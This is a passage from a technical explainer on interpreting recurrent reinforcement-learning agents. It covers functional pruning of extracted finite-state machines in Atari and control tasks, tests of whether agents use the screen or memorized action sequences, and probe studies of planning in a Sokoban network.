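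Differential attention also shows only why a unit in the observation code changed, not why the machine took a different branch, because the recurrent layer computes the next state using the whole code. If three units differ, only one may cause the machine to take the other branch, and the maps for the other two would then highlight pixels that play no part in the decision. The map also depends on which pair of observations the researcher picked from the two branches.

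Even a perfect map of this kind would not show whether the agent benefits from the decision. Danesh and colleagues often found decision points where the observations on different branches were extremely similar, and the graphs beyond the branches were often similar too, as if each handled the same situation. They suspected that many decision points were artifacts of training. A network can learn to branch on an arbitrary detail of the screen without playing any worse, as long as it learns to play well on every branch.

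### Functional pruning

To test this suspicion, Danesh and colleagues remove branches and measure the score. They call the procedure functional pruning, and it works as follows:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at each decision point.
2. At a decision point, start with the least visited branch.
3. Remove the branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most visited branch of that decision point instead.
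4. Run the changed machine and measure its score.
5. If the score has not fallen by more than a set tolerance, make the removal permanent. Otherwise restore the branch.
6. Continue with the next least visited branch, and then with the other decision points.

In the invented machine, suppose the agent plays 21 rounds and takes the branch to state 4 in 13 and the branch to state 5 in the other 8. Pruning first tries removing the branch to state 5. In those 8 rounds, the machine then goes to state 4 after $h$, so the agent goes up where it used to go down. If the agent still wins every round, the branch stays removed, and the machine repeats the same actions in every round.

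The pseudocode in the paper's appendix describes a different procedure. It tries removing only the least visited branch at each decision point, always starting from the original machine, and makes all the successful removals together at the end. A decision point with three branches would still have two afterwards. Removals that are harmless separately could also be harmful together. For example, an agent might need to refuel once and have two chances to do so, each on a different branch. It could still refuel after losing one of these branches, but not after losing both. The procedure in the paper's text tests the second removal after making the first, so it restores the second branch. The pseudocode tests each removal separately, so it would remove both.

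Pruning is meant to find out whether the observation mattered, so unlike minimization, it may change the recorded actions as long as the score holds up. The pruned machine is by design not equivalent to the original, but Danesh and colleagues note that the original remains available for actual use.

Pruning would be hard to apply to a minimal machine. In the invented example, state W leads to U on $b$, $g$ and $k$. Removing that branch would affect the end of the title screen, the choice in the middle of a round and the start of the next round at once, so a change in the score would not show which of the three caused it.

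Pruning removes the branch and measures the effect, so it provides the kind of experimental evidence that Atrey and colleagues found missing from most claims based on attention maps. In a deterministic game, a single run gives the exact score of the changed machine. If the game involves chance, the score is an estimate, and detecting a small loss may take many runs. Measuring the tolerance from the original score limits the total loss. If each test instead compared the new score with the previous one, ten removals that each lowered the score by 1% would reduce it by almost 10% in total.

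A failed removal is harder to interpret than a successful one. The procedure tries only the most visited branch, and a different branch might have worked. Changed actions can also lead to screens that never occurred in the recorded runs, so the machine may fail because its table has no suitable entry. If a branch survives pruning, the observation behind it may therefore matter, but confirming this requires further tests.

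When pruning removes every decision point without lowering the score, Danesh and colleagues call the original machine a pruned open-loop policy. They compare it to a driver who can take either of two equally good roads to a shop and chooses by whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature affects the route, but the driver could take the same road every time and arrive just as well.

The invented agent responds to $g$ and $h$ with different actions, even if it could win without distinguishing them, so its policy isn't open-loop in the ordinary sense. The label also applies only under the test's conditions. If the game varied so that going up after $h$ became a losing move, the same machine would need its second branch.

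## What pruning showed in Atari and control tasks

Danesh and colleagues could remove every branch from the extracted machine without lowering the agent's score in all seven Atari games they studied. They had to keep some branches in three control tasks, where each episode starts a little differently. *Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* first presented these results in 2020, and its final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021.

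### Agents, machines and scores

The games are Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, all in deterministic versions. Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest replace Freeway from Koul and colleagues' earlier set. The agents again learned with A3C and had a 32-unit GRU.

Danesh and colleagues extracted two machines for each game. The first used 32 code units for the memory and 50 for the features, and the second used 64 and 100. Their convolutional network ends in eight channels instead of four, so it computes 200 features. The feature codes have at most half as many units as the vector they encode, whereas in Koul and colleagues' Atari experiments the feature codes had at least as many units as the vector.

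The agents for CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander receive a short list of positions, angles and velocities instead of an image, and two small layers turn this list into eight features. The example CartPole command in *Differential_IG*, ecosyste.ms' copy of the attention tool's documentation, also sets a GRU of 32 units. The smallest bottlenecks in these tasks have four units each, which reduces the memory's 32 numbers to at most 81 codes.

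The table lists the machines discussed in the case studies below. In the Atari and CartPole rows, the first number of code units is for the memory and the second is for the features.

| Machine | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (64, 100) | 2 | 0 | 21, unchanged |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60, unchanged |
| Ms. Pac-Man (64, 100) | 34 | 0 | 20 points higher |
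| CartPole (4, 4) | 6 | 2 | 500, unchanged |
| Lunar Lander, smaller bottlenecks | 195 | 184 | 180.4 → 172.2 |
| Lunar Lander, larger bottlenecks | 249 | 230 | 204.9 → 197.3 |

An Acrobot machine with four code units in each bottleneck also kept two decision points, and its score fell slightly.

### Pong: even rounds and odd rounds

The Pong agent wins 21–0, taking every point with what Danesh and colleagues call a "kill shot", a stroke that the opponent fails to return. The shots are similar but not all identical, so something must make the agent vary them.

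The simplified diagram of the machine has one decision point, state 197, which the machine enters once per round and leaves by one of three branches. Each branch starts a loop of states that plays out a shot and returns to state 197. If the agent has a strategic reason for choosing one shot over another, that reason must depend on the screens it observes in this state.

Danesh and colleagues compared two of these screens, one from the branch to state 275 and one from the branch to state 352. They look almost identical. The attention map highlighted the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles, and closer inspection showed very slight differences in the ball's position and appearance. These differences occur because the game starts the ball from a slightly different place in even and odd rounds. The network had learned to tell even rounds from odd ones and to play a different shot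 in each.

This explanation covers only two of the loops, one for even rounds and one for odd, and Danesh and colleagues don't say when the agent takes the third. The paddle tips must also have differed between the two screens, because the method assigns zero to any pixel that is the same in both. The paddles, as well as the ball, could have contributed to the branch.

Danesh and colleagues removed every branch except the one to state 275, so the machine repeated a single loop in every round, and it still won 21–0. A sequence of actions that the agent had used in only some rounds also won the others, because the ball's displacement was too small to spoil the shot. This result holds regardless of which pixels mattered.

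The remaining policy is open-loop and depends on its memory, because each state in the loop marks how far the current shot has progressed. Koul and colleagues had concluded from their three-state Pong machine that the agent needed no memory.

Danesh and colleagues describe one decision point in the Pong machine, but their results list two for the same bottleneck sizes. The second may belong to the start or end of the game, which the drawing of the machine leaves out. With the smaller bottlenecks, the machine had no decision points even before pruning. Either the smaller codes did not distinguish between even and odd rounds, or the machine kept the two kinds of round in separate states throughout, so they never reached a common decision point.

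### Bowling and Ms. Pac-Man

Pruning removed all the branches from the Bowling machine with 630 states and five true decision points, and the score stayed at 60. A fixed sequence of actions was therefore enough here too, although the machine's 552 observation symbols made it look much more responsive to the screen than Koul and colleagues' machines for the game, which had one.

Ms. Pac-Man seems a harder case, since the ghosts move around the maze. The machine with 64 and 100 code units has 19 decision points outside the start-up and termination phases. At one of them, the attention map is brightest at a spot in the middle of the maze where Ms. Pac-Man appears on only one of the two screens. A weaker highlight marks a spot where a ghost appears on only one of them. Someone who saw only this map could easily conclude that the agent was choosing a route to escape the ghost.

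Pruning removed this branch along with all the others, and the score rose by 20 points. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the highlighted figures were arbitrary landmarks that the network used to tell one moment from another, with no benefit to its play. The gain is tiny, equal to two dots in the maze, but it shows that the branches together did not improve the score in this game.

In the Ms. Pac-Man machine, most branches occurred only once in a game, and no transition occurred more than four times. In Pong, by contrast, the agent repeats the same few loops until it wins. Danesh and colleagues take the lack of repetition in Ms. Pac-Man as a sign that the agent had hardly generalized its strategy. The low visit counts also make pruning somewhat arbitrary, because it keeps the most visited branch at each decision point, and many branches must have tied with one visit each.

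### The other four games

Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Boxing gave the same result with both pairs of bottleneck sizes. This contradicts how Koul and colleagues interpreted their own machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing, which they had compared to Tracker.

Boxing is the most surprising of the four because its machine had no decision points even before pruning. Its drawing is a straight path from the start of the match to the end. Danesh and colleagues write that no other game had an open-loop machine before pruning, although their smaller Pong machine has no decision points either.

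In the minimal Boxing machine, one state branches on screens that show the agent landing a punch, taking one, or standing at a distance from its opponent. These look like situations a boxer should respond to, but in the original machine they were successive moments on a single path, along which the memory kept track of time.

A branch can be unnecessary because both continuations contain the same actions, so that the screen affects only the memory codes, or because the actions differ but do equally well, as in Pong. Danesh and colleagues mention both possibilities in their appendix but don't report how many branches were of each kind. In Pong and Boxing, the score doesn't show which kind a branch is, because an agent can reach the maximum score in many ways.

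### The same test on stronger agents

A3C was an old algorithm, and its Space Invaders agent scored only 1,820 points. A stronger agent might rely more on its observations, so Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with agents trained by R2D2, a later algorithm that trains recurrent networks on stored sequences of past play. They replaced R2D2's usual LSTM with a GRU to match the other agents.

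In each cell with two values, the first is for 32 and 50 code units and the second for 64 and 100:

| Game | Decision points before | Decision points after | States before | States after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 3, 2 | 0 | 781, 718 | 619, 640 | 19, 18 |
| Boxing | 0, 0 | 0 | 1,320, 991 | 1,320, 991 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 2, 3 | 0 | 3,391, 2,019 | 3,110, 1,671 | 758, 763 |
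| Ms. Pac-Man | 21, 25 | 0 | 1,201, 1,181 | 982, 901 | 10,000, 10,000 |
| Pong | 0, 0 | 0 | 291, 309 | 291, 309 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 28, 19 | 0 | 2,819, 2,711 | 1,872, 1,896 | 381,000, 390,000 |
| Space Invaders | 63, 42 | 0 | 1,802, 2,182 | 1,562, 1,301 | 51,000, 52,000 |

By Danesh and colleagues' own scores, R2D2 outperformed A3C in Breakout and Space Invaders but not in Bowling or Pong, although they write that it did so in every environment they studied. In Breakout, the R2D2 agents beat the A3C agents' score of 404, and in Space Invaders they scored about 28 times as much as the A3C agents. In Bowling, the R2D2 agents scored 18 and 19, while the A3C agent scored 60. Both algorithms reached the maximum of 21 in Pong.

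The stronger Space Invaders agents matter most for the argument because they rule out the objection that only weak players ignore the screen. Their machines had more decision points than any other Atari machine in the table, yet pruning could remove every one of those points.

This result is also the hardest to explain. Like the single-symbol Bowling machines, a machine without branches starts repeating itself after at most as many steps as it has states. If the R2D2 agents also acted once every four frames, 1,301 states would last about 87 seconds, which is too short to score 52,000 points in Space Invaders. Either the pruned machine repeats a cycle of actions that keeps clearing the screen, as the Pong machine repeats its shot, or the state counts omit the copies that loop unrolling creates. Danesh and colleagues don't describe how the pruned machine plays, and because the scores are rounded,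 pruning could have lowered them slightly.

The Pong rows bear directly on Koul and colleagues' conclusion that their agent was reactive. The two R2D2 machines for Pong never branched on an observation, yet after minimization they have three and four states, with 15 and 14 symbols, and look much like Koul and colleagues' minimal Pong machines.

### CartPole

If pruning removed every branch from every machine, we could learn little about the agents from the results, because the procedure might be too lenient. The control tasks provide a check, because an agent can't do well in them without using its observations.

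Gymnasium, the library that succeeded OpenAI Gym, gives the task's rules in its *Cart Pole* documentation. The agent pushes the cart left or right at every step and earns one point per step, up to 500. The episode ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. The cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The starting differences between episodes are small, but any lean grows unless the agent corrects it, so a fixed list of pushes would soon fail.

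Pruning reduced the CartPole machine from six decision points to two and left its score at 500. The machine now spends most of its time in two states, pushing left in state 2 and right in state 3. It stays in each until an observation triggers a switch to the other.

- In **state 2**, the angular velocity of the pole determines the next state. If it is positive, meaning that the pole is turning to the right, the machine moves to state 3. Otherwise it keeps pushing left.
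- In **state 3**, both the angular velocity and the angle of the pole affect whether the machine keeps pushing right or returns to state 2.

Pushing the cart to the right moves the bottom of the pole to the right, which turns the pole back to the left. The rule in state 2 therefore starts to slow the pole as soon as it turns the wrong way. Once the push has reversed the pole's motion, the machine can return to state 2 and repeat the cycle.

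Velocity alone would not be enough for a full episode. An agent could stop the pole from turning while it still leaned a little to the right, but the cart would have to keep accelerating to the right to hold it there, until it ran off the track. The agent also needs the angle to correct the lean.

Programs that search directly for readable policies also use the pole's angle and velocity. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a decision tree with four paths that tests which way the pole leans and which way it is turning. If the pole leans left and is turning left, for example, the tree pushes left. *BASIL* (2025), which evolves sets of rules, found a single-rule policy with two conditions that also scores 500. The machine's use of angle and velocity is therefore a sensible solution to the task, unlike the use of even and odd rounds in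 Pong.

A CartPole agent doesn't need memory, because the four numbers in the observation describe the cart and pole completely. This machine may still use a little, since the conditions for switching differ between its two states. The number of states alone isn't evidence of memory, because a Moore machine needs at least one state for each action and this one has two actions. Suppose the pole leans to the right and has just begun to turn back to the left. In state 2, the machine would keep pushing left because the angular velocity is negative. In state 3, the angle also counts, and the machine might keep pushing right until the pole is upright. If so, the same observation leads to different actions depending on the previous push. The attention maps and plots that Danesh and colleagues present aren't enough to tell whether this happens.

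### Acrobot

An acrobot is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the joint between them. The motor is too weak to lift the chain directly, so the agent has to build up a swing. According to Gymnasium's *Acrobot*, the agent applies a torque of −1, 0 or +1 at each step, and both angles and both velocities start at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. The score of −77.1 before pruning means the agent took about 77 steps to reach the target height.

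The physics of the motor explains what a good policy has to do. Let $\theta_2$ be the angle of the second link relative to the first and $\tau$ the torque. Ignoring friction, the mechanical energy $E$ of the chain changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \tau\,\dot\theta_2$$

The motor adds energy when the torque has the same sign as the velocity of the middle joint, and removes energy when the signs differ. A good policy must therefore reverse the torque at about the time the joint changes direction.

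The pruned machine does this with two decision points:

1. In state 2 it applies a torque of −1 while the first link is on the positive side of its swing. The motor turns the second link in the negative direction and, by reaction, drives the first link further up.
2. When the velocity of the middle joint becomes positive, a torque of −1 would start to take energy out of the swing. At this point the machine moves to state 3.
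3. In state 3 it applies a torque of +1 as the links fall back, so the motor and gravity work in the same direction.
4. The first link swings up on the other side and stops. When its velocity becomes positive again, the machine returns to state 2.

Each pass through this loop adds energy until the free end reaches the target. The switch from state 2 to state 3 follows the energy formula exactly, but the switch back depends on the first link's velocity, so it matches the formula only to the extent that the two joints turn at about the same time.

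Control engineers had worked out a similar strategy by analysis. Spong and Praly (1997) describe swinging the second link in phase with the first so that each swing is larger than the last, and they note that a controller that switches between settings is enough. The recurrent agent found such a controller by trial and error, and it switches at the two decision points.

Danesh and colleagues tried several times but could not clearly explain the minimal machine for the same agent. That machine has three states, each connected to all the others, and it merges many kinds of observation. The pruned machine is easier to follow because each branch still occurs in one kind of situation.

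As in CartPole, the observation fully describes the chain's current state, so the policy doesn't need memory. *BASIL* reports an average score of −75.1 with three rules that test angles and velocities. This is slightly better than the agent's −77.1, though the two were tested on different episodes.

### Lunar Lander

Pruning left a large machine in only one task, Lunar Lander. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the craft starts at the top center of the screen with a push of random strength and direction. At each step the agent fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing. It earns points for moving toward the pad, flying slowly and staying level, plus 100 for a safe landing.

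Decision points make up 14% and 18% of the states in the two machines, compared with at most 3.5% in the R2D2 machines for Atari. Pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from the other. Danesh and colleagues infer that observations have a strong strategic role in this task.

The contrast with Atari is more reliable than the exact numbers. A few unlucky landings or a gap in the transition table can make a harmless removal look harmful, so some of the 184 and 230 remaining decision points may be unnecessary. But such errors seem unlikely to explain nearly all of them, and an agent can't correct its course without knowing which way it is drifting.

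Pruning lowered the two machines' scores by 4.5% and 3.7%, less than minimization did. Danesh and colleagues write that the pruned agents can still solve the task. Neither agent reaches the 200 points that the current documentation requires for solving it, though the agent with 180.4 points also fell short before pruning.

At most of the decision points examined, the attention maps give the greatest weight to the craft's distance from the ground. The decision point at the start of the flight is an exception, where the maps highlight horizontal and vertical velocity. Its three branches lead to firing the main, left or right engine, and the agent fires the one that counters the craft's initial drift.

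Danesh and colleagues add that the maps for this first decision give no weight to the craft's position or to whether its legs touch the ground, which matter more near the landing. The agent may well have learned to ignore these quantities at this stage, but the method would give nearly the same result even if it had not. All flights start from the same place with the legs in the air, so these quantities hardly differ between the branches. The random push changes the velocities, so they are almost the only quantities the maps could highlight.

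Even with these maps, Danesh and colleagues could not condense the whole machine into a short description. The CartPole and Acrobot machines each shrank to two states, which a person can follow by hand. But a Lunar Lander machine still has about 200 decision points, where the next move depends on what the craft is doing.

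## Whether the Atari agents really ignore what they see

One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines seems to ignore the screen before minimization and to respond to it in every state afterward. A Boxing machine changes in the same way. Both versions of each machine reproduce the recorded game exactly, so we can't tell from the recording which version describes the agent correctly.

### Two descriptions of one run

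These are the machines with 32 code units for the memory and 50 for the features:

| Game | Machine | States | Symbols | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | before minimization | 383 | 369 | 0 |
| Pong | minimal | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Boxing | before minimization | 1,274 | 1,270 | 0 |
| Boxing | minimal | 19 | 109 | 19 |

In the larger Pong machine, each state has only one recorded next state, so the machine goes through its states in a fixed order, as an open-loop policy would. The minimal machine has three states for a game with three actions, and it resembles the one Koul and colleagues interpreted as reactive.

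The decision points in the minimal machine were almost unavoidable. Merging 383 states into three puts about 128 in each on average, so the merged "up" state would be a decision point unless the same action followed "up" every time.

In a deterministic game, the time step determines the screen. Suppose the agent moves up at step 212, the only step when the ball is at a certain height. We can't tell from the recording whether the agent was responding to the ball or counting steps.

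In the notation for the discrete codes, the open-loop description requires a function $F$ and the reactive description a function $G$ such that, throughout the recorded run,

$$\hat h_t = F(\hat h_{t-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_t = G(\hat f_t)$$

$F$ exists if no memory code ever led to two different next codes, and $G$ exists if no observation symbol ever came with two different actions. When codes seldom recur, there are few chances for either condition to fail, so both functions can exist at once, as in the invented four-state example.

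The minimal Boxing machine doesn't quite fit the reactive description. It has 19 states and the game has 18 actions, so unless the program failed to find a smaller machine, some symbol led to different actions at different times. But this is weak evidence of a policy that combines memory and observations, because a single symbol that recurred with a different action could produce the extra state.

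### Three meanings of "ignoring the screen"

The statement that an agent ignores the screen can mean any of these:

- The network ignores the image. If its memory stayed the same and the screen changed, it would still compute the same next memory and the same action.
- The recorded run never required the image. Each memory code was always followed by the same next code, so knowing the memory was enough to predict what came next.
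- A fixed sequence of actions scores as well as the agent.

If the network ignores the image, the other two statements are also true in a deterministic game, but neither of them implies that the network ignores the image.

In a deterministic game, replaying any agent's recorded actions as a fixed sequence gives the same score, even if the agent used every screen to choose those actions. Functional pruning shows that the machine can do without particular branches. It therefore helps identify which of the agent's distinctions the score depends on, but not whether the network used what was on the screen.

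Counting decision points before pruning tests whether the run required the image. The Boxing machines and the Pong machine above have no decision points, so their runs did not require it. But a network that depends entirely on the screen could also produce a machine with no decision points. Suppose the network's memory held only a detailed copy of the current screen. If no screen appeared twice, no memory code would recur, so each code would have only one recorded next code and the machine would have no decision points.

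The best evidence that a network ignores the image comes from Koul and colleagues' Bowling and Freeway machines, where every screen had the same feature code, so the recurrent layer received a constant input. In the Pong machine with 383 states, the recurrent layer received 369 different codes, but Danesh and colleagues don't report whether the layer would have behaved differently given a different code at the same moment.

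Koul and colleagues' conclusion that Pong needs no memory is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the network doesn't use its memory, that the recorded run didn't require memory, or that a rule that maps each screen to an action would score as well. Their three-state machine supports the last two readings for that run.

### How well fixed sequences score

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how far memorization can get in Atari games in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The original console had no source of random numbers, and the standard research software always started each game in the same state. They tested an algorithm that exploits this, called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the action and observation histories it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for something better. Because the game is deterministic,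 the algorithm only has to try a history once to know its exact score.

According to Machado and colleagues, an earlier evaluation found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. But in their own comparison, it beat the Deep Q-Network (DQN) on only two of five games after 50 million frames.

They then introduced sticky actions, which make the game slightly unpredictable. If the agent chooses action $a$, the game executes

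$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $\varsigma$ is 0.25. With a frame-skip of four, the game makes this random choice at each frame until the new action takes effect. A new action therefore starts on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in about 19%, and the game misses it completely in only 0.4%.

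These delays are small, but they accumulate. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can adjust after a delay, but a fixed sequence continues unchanged.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
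| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. The Deep Q-Network lost at most 11% in any of the five games.

A game can have a good fixed sequence of actions even if the Brute scores low in it. In Freeway, Koul and colleagues' agent scored 21 by going up at every step, but the Brute didn't find that sequence and scored 1.1.

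These results also don't show how an agent trained in a deterministic game would cope with sticky actions, because Machado and colleagues tested each algorithm under the conditions it was trained in. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which they reproduce, comes closer to testing this. It used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, on 61 Atari games. Networks evolved without randomness did significantly worse when mild randomness was added. Networks evolved with some randomness did worse than those networks in the deterministic games but were more robust. Training in a deterministic game can therefore produce agents that depend on the game repeating exactly.

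### Whether the pruning result was inevitable

Danesh and colleagues argue that their Atari results were not inevitable. Every deterministic game has open-loop solutions, but a recurrent network won't necessarily learn one, and most of theirs didn't. Before pruning, most of the machines branched on observations. Danesh and colleagues would have expected these branches to help the policy handle more situations, but found that the agents could do without them.

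The reply is correct about what networks learn, but it doesn't show how much the pruning result depends on the agents and how much on the games. An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could train an agent with sticky actions, confirm that it relies on the screen, and then extract and prune its machine in the deterministic version of the game. If pruning still removed every branch, the result would mainly reflect the game. If some branches remained, the original agents' lack of necessary branches would reflect a real difference in what they had learned. Danesh and colleagues report no such experiment for Atari. Pruning did leave branches in place in their control tasks, but those tasks also start differently each time.

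### How to test whether the network uses the image

The most direct test is to change the screen while keeping the memory fixed. A researcher could stop the Pong agent at step 212, keep its memory vector, and replace the current screen with the one from step 300. If the network ignores images, the next memory and the action probabilities will be exactly the same as with the original screen. If the next memory differs, the network uses the image, and if the action probabilities differ, the image also affects the agent's choices. The test can run on the original recurrent policy, without a bottleneck or a transition table, so extraction errors can't affect the result.

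The combination of memory and screen might never occur in a real game. This matters for a claim about how the agent behaves in play, though not for a claim about everything the network computes. A test with noisy games avoids this problem. In the noisy runs that Koul and colleagues recorded to train their bottlenecks, random actions replaced some of the policy's choices. The recurrent layer receives only the observation features and its previous memory, not the action the game executed. If it ignored the features, its memory would go through the same sequence in every noisy run.

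Koul and colleagues report that the noise made bottleneck training more robust. If a network ignored its images, the noise could have added new features but no new memory vectors. The improvement is therefore a weak hint that the memory of at least some agents responded to the screen. Comparing the memory sequences game by game would give a clear answer, but they don't report this comparison.

Random starts are less informative about whether an agent uses what it sees. One common method makes the agent wait for a random number of steps before it takes control. With a maximum of 30 idle steps, there are only 31 possible starts, and the game is still deterministic after each one. An agent could learn a sequence of actions for each start and use the first few screens to choose between them. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well with random starts, and that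 the idle steps have no effect in Freeway.

Sticky actions change the game throughout, so an agent that kept a high score in Pong under them would almost certainly be using the screen. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the agent might use the screen but respond badly to positions it never encountered in training.

### The trials on stochastic Atari

Danesh and colleagues tried their method on Atari games with randomness but could not easily analyze the resulting machines. The sequences of discrete states from different episodes overlapped somewhat, but most states occurred in only one episode. They give no scores or counts for these trials.

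These networks' memory went through different sequences of states in different episodes, so something on the screen must have changed it. A memory that starts with the same values and ignores the screen would go through the same sequence every time. The screen could still have had little effect on the actions, and agents trained in deterministic games might behave differently.

Danesh and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of overlap. One is that the method is inadequate, either because the bottleneck gives different codes to memories that the policy treats as the same, or because the reductions fail to reveal a structure that the machines share. This is plausible because a QBN also encodes details of the memory that have no effect on the action. If those details vary with the screen, the codes will seldom recur.

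The other explanation is that the policies consist of many stored trajectories. When a new observation arrives, the network would match it to the most similar stored pattern and continue from there. Such an agent would use the screen to find its place in a memorized sequence and could play with almost no visual input in between. The Pong agent's different shots for even and odd rounds would be a simple example.

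The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the bottleneck separates memories that don't need separating, the agent should still play well when memories with similar action probabilities are swapped between episodes. If the policy stores trajectories, its play should get worse as the game moves further from situations in the training data. Danesh and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. They note that better ways of training recurrent policies would be needed if the policies store trajectories, and a better extraction method if the current one is inadequate.

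### Agents that look at the wrong thing

Later work on modified Atari games shows that an agent can depend heavily on the screen without using it as a person would. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered that Pong agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle to position their own. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height.

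Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this with a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball is moving toward the agent. They made the change by overwriting values in the game's working memory. Their collection of such changes, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations on over 33 games, up from 50 on 16 games in the first version. The paper describing that version, *HackAtari* (2024), had already argued that maps of important pixels are not enough to detect such problems. For the Pong agents, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to follow everything that matters.

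Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agents that had learned only on the original games, without training them further on the variations. They had trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections. The table shows three of the six:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player recolored red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
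| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The changes didn't generally make the games harder for people. Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 volunteers practice 15 of the games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a modified version. The volunteers' average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents overall, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

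These results don't show that Danesh and colleagues' recurrent agents used the screen. The agents in the table received the last four frames and had no other memory, so they had to use the screen to vary their actions at all. They also trained with sticky actions, which make a memorized sequence unreliable. The results do show which parts of the screen affected these agents' performance. In Breakout, DQN and PPO lost none of their performance when the bricks changed color, but almost all of it when the paddle and ball did.

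Recoloring would also be a good test for the recurrent agents, because it changes the image but not the rules of the game. An agent that ignored the screen would take the same actions and get the same score. Black cars should not affect Koul and colleagues' Freeway agent. The motionless opponent in Pong is a less suitable test. It can change the course of the game, so even a fixed sequence of actions could score differently.

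### A recurrent agent that can't rely on one sequence

Memorizing one sequence of actions is useless in Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze and can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels and tested it on separate ones. Each level has a different arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, so the agent has to look at the screen at least once to know what to do.

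The network's memory has a set of numbers for every square of the maze. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict from these numbers which way a box would next leave each square. It predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information, so they also edited the memory to make the probe predict a different direction. The agent's behavior changed accordingly in 49% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases.

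They also found that showing the agent the first screen six times before it could move raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. The repeated screens contained no new information, and a reactive policy would have responded to each in the same way. The improvement therefore depended on how the network's memory changed during those steps.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues located the plan more precisely in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one value per square. They labeled 59 of these "path channels" because a high value at a square indicates that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. To test whether the network needs to store these values, they set a group of channels to zero before an update and let the network recompute them from the observation and the remaining channels.

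| Stored values erased | Reduction in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Both groups had 37 channels, so the number of channels erased can't be the only cause of the effect. This experiment resembles the memory test missing for Pong, in which a researcher would replace the hidden state with a constant vector. It shows that the Sokoban network uses its memory, whereas a minimal machine shows only whether the recorded run can be described without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four other networks they trained independently.

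The Sokoban network uses memory to build and keep a plan. The screen shows the complete state of the puzzle, so the network doesn't need memory to make up for missing information, as the agent in Tracker does when it has to remember a signal that has disappeared. An agent can therefore rely on its memory even when the task is fully observable.

Varying the levels doesn't by itself force the agent to keep watching. The moves are deterministic, so an agent could in principle work out the whole solution from the first screen and then carry it out without looking again. But in the 2024 study, when the agent was forced into a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it once the interference stopped. This would be difficult if the agent no longer registered where the boxes were.

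## Finite-state controllers built with changed bottlenecks

In the experiments so far, researchers measured an extracted machine's score by running it. If the environment is a POMDP whose transition probabilities are all known, we can compute the expected score exactly instead. A finite-state controller, or FSC, has a finite set of memory nodes. In node $n$, after observation $z$, it takes action $a$ with probability $\alpha(a \mid n, z)$ and moves to node $n'$ with probability $\eta(n' \mid n, z)$. The environment's state $s$ and the node $n$ together determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so the pairs $(s, n)$ form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. With $z = O(s)$ as the observation in state $s$, Hudák and colleagues write its transition probabilities as

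$$T(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, z) \sum_a \alpha(a \mid n, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

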